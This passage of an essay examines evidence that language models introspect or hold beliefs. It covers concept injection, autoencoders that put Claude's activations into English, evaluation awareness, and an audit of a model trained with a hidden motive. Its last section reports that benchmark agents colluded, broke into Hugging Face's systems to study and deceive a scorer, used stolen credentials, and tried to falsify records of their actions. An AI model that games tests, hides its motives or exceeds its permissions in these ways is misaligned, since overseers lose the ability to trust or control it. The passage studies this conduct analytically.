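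The circuit in Gemma is more elaborate than that. Macar and colleagues showed that it responds to changes in many directions and that no single direction explains the detections. It is still unclear whether the circuit, when it suppresses a default "No", represents that the model's state is unusual or only reacts as a sensitive alarm would.

Injections also made the open models more likely to say "yes" in general, but this bias didn't explain all of their "yes" answers. At a layer and strength where Qwen seemed to be introspecting well, Lederman and Mahowald found that it claimed 29% of the time to feel as if it had hands. It also agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate for the real question. *Introspection or entropy?* examines the same bias and concludes that current open models don't meet its conditions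 for introspection. A comment on *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes a test that avoids the problem by injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A tendency to say "yes" doesn't help with this test, and larger models did better on it. However, a mechanism that only detects a disturbance and its location might also pass.

### Trained to say no

Whether a model reports an injection also depends on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma, before chat training, claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Another model, OLMo, could tell the difference only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Chat training may also teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to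 refuse requests, its detection rate at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that a Qwen model's replies denied the injections, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of them that faded towards the end of the network. When they added accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

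So a denial is weak evidence. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, and that a model detects 39% of injections and never raises a false alarm, roughly like Gemma at its usual setting. If it says "no", the chance that there was an injection is

P(injection | "no") = (0.5 × 0.61) / (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.38

which is not much lower than the 50% the researcher started with. A "yes" would settle the matter, but only because nothing else in these trials makes the model say "yes". Once the trials include odd prompts like those of Singh and colleagues, a "yes" is worth much less.

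In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection in open models, and that the companies with stronger models now have to show that theirs are different. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, although it may be years before outsiders can check whether the stronger models differ.

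### Reporting a belief

Even a perfect score on the injection test would show only that a model can report which concept is active. Chalmers wants to log propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, and a concept like "bread" is not a proposition that a model could believe.

Reports of belief may not need introspection. If you ask someone whether they believe it will rain, they usually look at the sky or recall the forecast instead of examining their own mind. Singh and colleagues mention this view of self-knowledge, which the philosopher Alex Byrne has defended. A model could likewise answer "Do you believe that Paris is the capital of France?" by retrieving the capital of France. Its "yes" would then be only as good a sign of belief as a statement that Paris is the capital, and the doubts about lies, role-play and common opinion apply equally to both.

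Introspection would be useful for questions that facts about the world don't settle, such as how strongly a model holds a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested this in 2026, and Singh and colleagues re-examined it. The prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by claiming that Rome was the capital of France. The researchers measured from the activations how strongly each answer was represented, sorted the measurements into three levels, and had the model predict the level from examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46% of the time for the answer it had originally learned. But a simple classifier that received only the initial embeddings of names such as "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time, so the model may have relied on something like how well known the names are rather than on its beliefs.

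Models can sometimes predict their own behaviour better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained two models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, and the first was better at predicting what it would do in new situations. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models also have this kind of advantage, but that it doesn't carry over easily from one task to another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed and cites a study in which models' judgements of grammar matched their own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. A model could also predict its behaviour by imagining the situation and generating a response, much as people find out what they would order by picturing the menu. That gives it knowledge of its dispositions that others lack, but doesn't require it to represent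 any inner state.

The most encouraging result for attitudes concerns preferences. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give random weights to the features of the options in a decision, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common ideas about what matters in such a decision, which is how Nisbett and Wilson explained their participants' reports. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training and not observed any decision as they made it. Their reports would still be useful for learning about dispositional attitudes, just as people can know that they are stingy without noticing it each time they leave a small tip.

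### Reporting an intention

In one experiment, Lindsey came close to asking Claude about its intentions. He inserted "bread" as Claude's reply at a point where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that reply, Claude tended to accept the word as its own. So its answer depended on its earlier activations, not just on how badly the word fitted the conversation.

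Yet the answer was wrong, because Lindsey, not Claude, had chosen the word. People make a similar mistake. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred it.

Claude seems to have checked whether the concept was active beforehand, which is a poor test of intention. In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models *not* to think about a word while they copied out a sentence, and they still represented it more than usual. So if someone told Claude to avoid the word "bread" and then inserted it as Claude's reply, the concept would probably have been active even though Claude had been told not to say it. If Claude still accepted the word as intended, its report would be tracking the concept and not an intention.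 If it disowned the word, that would be much better evidence that it can tell what it meant to say from what it merely had in mind.

A model's statements about what it is going to do are easier to assess. On Anscombe's account, someone who expresses an intention to fail an exam isn't describing an inner state they have observed, so we check what they do in the exam rather than whether they observed that state correctly. When a model writes that it will try a smaller case first, we can likewise check whether it does so, and whether it finds another way if something prevents it. We can't check an explanation given afterwards in this way, such as Claude's account of its sum, because the action has already happened and several reasons may fit it. Šekrst and Geld argue that the same difficulty arises when a second model describes the first one's activations. It also arises when someone reads an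 agent's transcript to find out why it acted.

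## Activations translated into sentences and the belief of being tested

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder uses a modified copy of Claude to describe, in English, a single activation from the middle of Claude's processing, rather than asking Claude what it is thinking. The sentence about "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" came from such a description. Based on results like this, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it worries them because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

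### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is a piece of English text. The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The *verbalizer* receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation. The activation itself goes into the prompt at a point where the embedding of a word would normally be. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
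- The *reconstructor* reads those passages and nothing else, and outputs a list of numbers as its guess at the activation.

If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstructor's guess, training makes this loss as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the real activation and the guess. The researchers report progress as the share of variance recovered,

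1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early attempts without any preparation, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions were improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a "warm start" to prevent this. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked what a language model must be thinking about there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses, and the researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". After the warm start, the reconstructions typically recovered 30–40% of the variance. Further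 training rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions and penalised it for straying from its earlier style, which raised the figure to 60–80%.

The two parts could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

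### Editing the description

The best evidence that the content of a description matters comes from experiments that changed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, in which an earlier study had found signs of "rabbit" at the end of the first line. The verbalizer's description of that point in Opus 4.6 also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added a multiple of the difference,

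Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

to Claude's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other lines were less coherent, and one ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse", at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan.

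Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A line of code in the prompt gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude usually answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference to the activation at a single token in the prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured Claude's "latent belief about the situation".

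Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The difference between the two reconstructions encodes the content of the edit, so Claude may have responded as it would to a prompt that said even numbers are penalised. The altered state could be a belief, but it could also be a record of the instructions or a disposition to produce a certain kind of number. This reading seems right. The experiment gives good evidence about the state's content, because reversing the meaning of the description moved Claude's behaviour in the matching direction, which was not guaranteed. It gives much less evidence that the state is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often Claude chose even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

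### How a transcript came to count as aware

To get the figures of 26% for SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for ordinary conversations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's side of each transcript, excluding tool calls. The verbalizer described the activation at each token, and a grader model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. One positive judgement was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

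Under this rule a few descriptions can produce a large percentage. Suppose that every description has the same independent chance p of a positive judgement. Then

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.26

gives p ≈ 0.006, or about one description in 170. Had the researchers sampled 500 tokens per transcript, the same p would have given 95%. They call the rule arbitrary themselves, and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The comparison with ordinary conversations holds up better, because the same arithmetic gives fewer than one description in 5,000 there.

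A bigger problem for the word "believed" is that the grader sometimes accepted recognition of a benchmark's format as awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, one accepted description contained "this is a safety evaluation context", which at least mentions an evaluation. For SWE-bench, "Consistent with swebench task format" was enough, as was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A model could recognise a format without believing it is being tested, just as a student practising at home can recognise the style of a past exam paper without believing they are sitting the exam. The warm start also taught the verbalizer to look for a document's type, since the prompt for the summaries listed genre among the features to consider.

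The method also missed suspicion that Claude stated openly. In the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the descriptions revealed. Sampling explains part of this, because a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss one remark in a response of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark showed no sign that Claude suspected a test. A description that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that Claude had no suspicion.

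### Three ways to raise or lower the suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state plainly that "the model's true belief is unobservable", so they could not compare the descriptions with it. They instead changed the circumstances in three ways that ought to make the belief stronger or weaker:

- *Tests and ordinary use.* They compared 16 evaluations with real conversations and coding sessions. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced any suspicion. Two of 50 coding sessions also counted as aware, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations.
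- *Steering.* They subtracted Claude's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a matching prompt that told it that it was undergoing testing. Adding this difference during six evaluations raised the measured awareness, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- *Realism.* They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

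Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside Claude tracks the difference between evaluations and ordinary use, but they deny that these results show what the state is. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would have changed in the same way under all three manipulations.

The objection is strongest against the realism edits. Turning a chemistry question into a chatty message makes it less likely to be a test, but it also removes the lettered options and the stiff wording. Steering is a little different because the researchers derived the direction from a statement about testing rather than from contrived prompts. But adding that direction to the layers the verbalizer reads should lead it to write about tests whether or not Claude believes it is in one, much as injecting "bread" makes a model write about bread. The result confirms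 that the verbalizer responds to the direction, but it can't show that Claude represents its own situation as a test without steering.

The same doubt applies to studies that use simpler tools. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined. In a 2026 preprint cited by *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Viliana Devbunova asks whether such probes detect anything beyond the prompt's format.

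### Picking out a state and describing it

Some of the verbalizer's claims are false. For example, when it was given a text about Korean historical records, its output included a source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that most false claims were related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

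Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report worse results for smaller, open models. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for such models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. When they repeated the training on three models, false or unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. For example, when a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one verbalizer produced three other names, including Kristopher Ellis. However, another model that read only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

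The count of unsupported claims is a slightly unfair measure of the method. At the end of the couplet's first line, the text so far doesn't support "rabbit", but the word is a good description of what Claude was about to do. The claims that interest an auditor most are usually ones the text doesn't support, but nothing in the description distinguishes them from an invented name.

Šekrst and Geld explain how a description can be both useful and unreliable. They imagine a description that links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The claim about softening bad news is about what the state does, but it is rewarded only if its wording happens to bring the reconstruction closer. A false claim with a similar effect would be rewarded as much. Šekrst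 and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick them out without knowing what the suspect did that night.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the distinction between identifying a state and describing it accurately. A model wrote a short true account of each conversation, along with false versions that changed one or two details, such as "copyright" for "trademark". Readers who had only the verbalizer's description ranked the candidates. A score of 0% means the description helped no more than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, were 58% to 74% when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, but scores across two models were only about 12% to 28% when the alternatives were the false versions.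 Some readers did no better than zero on the false versions once the true account was reworded. A reader with the actual transcript scored 92% to 100%.

Denamganaï also proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Suppose that a verbalizer swaps the words "mouse" and "rabbit", and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but a person reading the text will take rabbits for mice and mice for rabbits. Quine's linguist faced the same kind of problem. The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes, and the experiments with paraphrase and French suggest that Claude's verbalizer mostly uses words normally.

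Natural language autoencoders also fail in more ordinary ways. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder that was warm-started only on implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes reconstructions that depend on the wording of a false claim.

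Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that, on average, the reconstruction was worse without a true claim than without a false one. This is some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more, but the trend was noisy, and every claim they tested was about the text Claude had read. The experiment gives no evidence about claims such as "Claude suspects a test", because nobody could label them true or false.

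### The translator's own knowledge

The verbalizer is itself a language model, so its description of an activation might come partly from what it learned in its own training and not from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with two older kinds of translator. One was an early *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

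They taught a target model facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food, and asked the oracle to read those facts from the target's activations. When a person's country was one that their name would suggest, the oracle got it right 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. The oracle had evidently been guessing from the names. In another experiment, they taught the oracle facts that the target had never learned. It then gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, though the target didn't know the answer. (There were at most ten foods to choose from, so luck accounts for part of this.)

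Oracles can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In one condition, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on the activations of a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, although probes could still find the word inside the oracle. This oracle seems to have learned not to mention a concept that was present throughout its training. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that the confidence stated by four oracles was not a useful guide to whether they were right. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one.

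Natural language autoencoders have done better in a similar test. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the activations of a model that had learned to hide a word and subtracted those of the original model. The original model's verbalizer then described the difference, and it recovered most of the secret words. It had never learned which word each model was hiding, so the information must have come from the activations. The researchers also combined activations as in "king − man + woman". The descriptions named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one.

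These results make it unlikely that verbalizers only guess. But they concern single words, and a verbalizer could decode "test" from an activation and generate the rest of "the model suspects a test" itself.

### An audit for a hidden motive

Anthropic's most practical test of the method raises the same question about where the knowledge came from. The test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases while concealing why.

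An AI auditor questioned this model to find the single cause of its odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the autoencoder but no access to the training data, and in under 3% with other tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate in it, and found descriptions of the activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

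Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made this verbalizer from a copy of the target, so its own weights contained the story of the Oxford study. If it mentioned the study, the information may have come from those weights rather than from the target's activations. This hardly matters to the auditor, because the target had stored the same information. The success is therefore good evidence of dispositional knowledge, but weaker evidence that the target was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activations did contribute.

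The scoring rule also didn't require auditors to establish a motive. An auditor won if it showed that the model knew its habits matched documented biases of reward models. The researchers knew this model wanted to exploit those biases because they had trained it to. An ordinary model that knows examiners like long answers may or may not be writing a long answer for that reason.

### Hypotheses and checks

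Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated many of these objections. They don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true. They found that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, but they treat even these as hypotheses to check in other ways.

Some of these checks are convincing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the reply in its original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested Claude had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on its own result. The researchers confirmed this by tracing which features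 had contributed to the answer.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge all this, but reply that the advice works best where it is least needed. Ordinary behaviour can be checked against other evidence, such as training data, but there may be no independent record of an unspoken belief or a concealed goal. They propose that researchers report what identifies a state separately from what supposedly explains it, and treat the explanation as a hypothesis until an experiment supports it. They also suggest an easy experiment: edit the explanatory part, steer the model with the difference, and see whether it behaves as the edited explanation implies. The experiment with penalised numbers already had this form.

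One could also ask Claude whether a transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder, because the question might prompt Claude to notice clues it had overlooked while answering. They think the verbalizer has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation, and they add that it may be honest about the activation even if Claude would lie. Both points are reasonable, but the verbalizer could be honest and still unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain, and Li and colleagues' results show that older translators did much the same.

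The method may improve. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended it to use several layers and positions at once and reduced the number of false claims. The paper also found that long training can make a verbalizer worse at some auditing tasks. Lek and colleagues changed the training signal and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. Neither change provides a way to check whether Claude held a particular belief.

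### Taking the belief apart

The statement "Claude believed that it was being tested" combines several claims that could be true or false independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reaches a similar conclusion about evaluation awareness from experiments on open models.

The description has to come from Claude's activation, not from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Researchers could use Li and colleagues' method to invent a benchmark, teach only the verbalizer about it, and give Claude problems in that format. If the descriptions name the invented benchmark, the verbalizer supplied the name. The "swebench" descriptions would then be poor evidence that Claude had recognised anything.

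The activations must also differ between tests and real use for some reason other than format. This would be false if the difference disappeared when researchers matched the two sets of prompts for length, layout and style. Devbunova's question about probes applies here, and the realism edits don't answer it because they changed the format and the likelihood of a test at the same time.

Even if there is a difference beyond format, the state may not be about testing. The sentence that Anthropic quotes most often describes a constructed scenario designed to manipulate Claude, and a sensible person would think the same of a fraudster's e-mail. *Propensity Inference* (2026) shows how easily these ideas are merged, since its grader checks whether a model suspects that it is "being evaluated, tested, or placed in an artificial scenario". Researchers could separate them by comparing artificial scenes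 that are not tests, such as a murder mystery that a user has set up for fun, with dull requests that include believable evidence that someone is evaluating the replies. If the state is strong in the murder mystery and weak in the dull test, it tracks artificiality.

A state about testing may still not be a belief. The two coding sessions that counted as aware were about designing evaluations, so talk of tests can be enough to trigger the measure. One could compare a conversation in which Claude discusses somebody else's evaluation with one in which it has good evidence that it is being evaluated itself. If the state is equally strong in both, it represents the topic. By the usual standards, a belief should also respond to evidence and combine with other beliefs. If Claude believes that the engineer in the blackmail test is fictional, it should expect no real person to read its e-mails. If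 it confidently predicts how he will reply and how his colleagues will react, and never treats these as events in a story, the claim that it disbelieves the scene is doubtful.

The value of the safety test depends on whether the belief affected Claude's conduct. Researchers could weaken the state during the blackmail test and compare the rate of blackmail with the rate after unrelated changes of the same size. If weakening the state makes no difference, Claude's good behaviour didn't depend on it, even if the belief was real. If blackmail becomes more common, the state mattered, though they would still have to check that the change hadn't also made Claude less cautious in general.

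The last claim is that Claude kept its suspicion to itself. If Claude readily answers "yes" when asked whether the scene is a test, and the state was already strong before the question, then it had merely not mentioned its suspicion. A denial would be harder to interpret, because Claude might be concealing the suspicion or unable to report it.

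## Motives attributed to AI agents in two incidents of 2026

Long before anyone could examine a brain, people attributed beliefs and desires to one another based on what they did and said. Daniel Dennett based his version of interpretationism on this practice. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. Each can be applied to a chess computer whose opponent has left a queen undefended. From the *physical stance*, one calculates the computer's next state using its circuits and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it works as its makers intended and traces its program step by step. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the computer as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. One would predict that it will take the queen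 because it wants to win and knows where the queen is. This prediction takes a few seconds and is usually right.

Dennett is willing to adopt the intentional stance even towards a thermostat like the one Chalmers mentions, but it has so few attitudes that hardly anything makes them about rooms in particular. If we connect the same device to a water tank, its "belief" that the room is too cold becomes a "belief" that the water is too low. A system with richer senses and more varied behaviour has attitudes that fit far fewer situations, and Dennett thinks a person differs from a thermostat only in degree. A lectern doesn't qualify at all, because saying that it wants to stay where it is wouldn't tell us anything we didn't already know about what it will do.

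### Compression and truth

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains in what sense beliefs are real. A pattern exists in some data, on his account, if one can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. For a motive, the condition is roughly

length of the motive + length of the list of exceptions < length of the full list

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, which take 1,000 bits to list. Someone proposes a motive that takes 100 bits to state and correctly predicts 900 of the choices. Identifying the 100 wrong predictions takes about 469 bits, so the full description takes about 569 bits and the motive has captured a pattern. If the motive predicted only 550 choices correctly, identifying the exceptions would take about 993 bits, and the full description would take about 1,093 bits, more than listing the choices directly.

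One objection is that a useful description may be false. Sailors can navigate accurately by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though no such sphere exists. An agent might likewise behave as if it wanted something without wanting anything.

Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman on the telephone learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. An Earthling who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians reach the same prediction by an enormous calculation, and the Earthling's success looks like magic to them. They have missed that the prediction would still have held if the husband had taken another road or gone to another shop. This regularity exists whether or not anyone uses it, and an interpreter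 who attributes the wrong desires to the husband will predict his behavior less well.

The reply shows that attributions of belief and desire can be right or wrong, but it won't satisfy a representationalist, who wants to know what inside the husband produces the regularity. The sailors' sphere suggests a test both sides can accept. The sphere works from the deck of a ship but would fail for someone travelling between the stars. Similarly, a motive inferred from one situation may fit only that situation, so an investigator should change the situation and check whether the motive still predicts what the agent does.

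### The scorer and the answer keys

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a given program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The test makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

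METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Two investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

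The most persuasive part of their account is that the agents were mistaken about how they would be scored. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and METR found that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to make a false success look genuine, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

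Someone who knew only how OpenAI really scored the test would have predicted that the agents would submit their flags and stop. Predicting what they did requires knowing what they believed. When an agent's beliefs are all correct, we can explain its behavior equally well by the beliefs or by the facts, so a false belief that guides hundreds of agents for days is unusually good evidence for the intentional stance. The objection that the agents were only continuing text that contained the paper's description of a scorer doesn't offer a shorter description of what they did, and people also get many of their beliefs from reading.

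There is less evidence about which motive came first. METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label every reason they found, so one transcript could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
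| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents had both of the first two labels (97 + 89 − 100 = 86), so it's impossible to tell from these counts which of the two motives drove them. METR's analysis agents also picked a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these judgements in detail and says the distinction between the two motives is often ambiguous. For example, an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt because it contained a solution or because it showed how the scorer had treated one.

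Their conduct gives better support. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. Before the attack, most of their messages concerned ways of deceiving the scorer. They pursued several quite different approaches to this at once, which is what Bratman would expect of agents with a settled end and what the rhyming experiments never clearly showed. One agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the search there turned up no connection to the programs they had to break into. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.)

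The agents presumably wanted to learn about the scorer more to pass than out of curiosity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, gives their most common reason as learning how the scorer works in order to trick it or tamper with it.

### What the transcripts rule out

The agents did not think that the attack was part of their task. METR sampled transcripts to check this and found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task's scope. It saw no agent conclude that the attack was intended. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It would be strange for so many agents to write that they were breaking the rules if they thought they were following them, although written reasoning can leave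 out what influenced a decision.

It also seems unlikely that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, although the evidence is a few anecdotes. One agent chose not to use a credential that would have let it delete or restart the company's machines, citing the ethical risk. When another asked whether it could e-mail a real researcher for access to some data, a third vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied. METR stresses that such ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

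It is harder to tell whether the agents wanted to pass or to help each other. Some ended their own runs to gain information that only the others could use. Most of these believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they may have had little to lose. One with a large budget left agreed to give up its run after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were perhaps near zero. Another prepared an experiment on the scorer for the common good, but deleted it minutes before submitting its work. It had estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its own result in more than 20%. All this fits agents that put their own success first and help when they have little to lose, but it also fits agents that do what other agents ask. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That training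 might explain the cooperation without any concern for peers, but investigating it was outside METR's remit.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small successful tests of this. In the written reasoning that METR found, their aim was nearly always to get past the scorer, though their conduct alone might suggest that they wanted to hide from people. They also showed no interest in falsifying the reasoning itself, which a human reader would have seen. This is a reasonable argument that they were not hiding from people, but METR points out that they may have learned to disregard readers of their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it.

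METR's two main sources were the messages and the transcripts, and neither records activations. Activations might have shown whether the state that tracked the scorer was active when an agent decided to join, though nobody has examples with known motives from which to learn how a motive appears in activations. Asking the model new questions or running it again under different conditions would have helped more, but neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could do so for the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

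METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which adds doubt about the motives attributed to the agents. This OpenAI model also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. A model that adopts an agent's point of view will tend to accept the agent's stated reasons as its real ones.

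In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI discusses reward hacking (getting a high score by means that defeat the purpose of the test) and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. These explanations are from the design stance, and they are compatible with METR's, since training might have produced agents that want to pass by almost any means. But training might also have produced a mere habit of investigating scorers, in which case one would expect the agents to investigate them even when this could not improve their results.

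### Washoe and the swan

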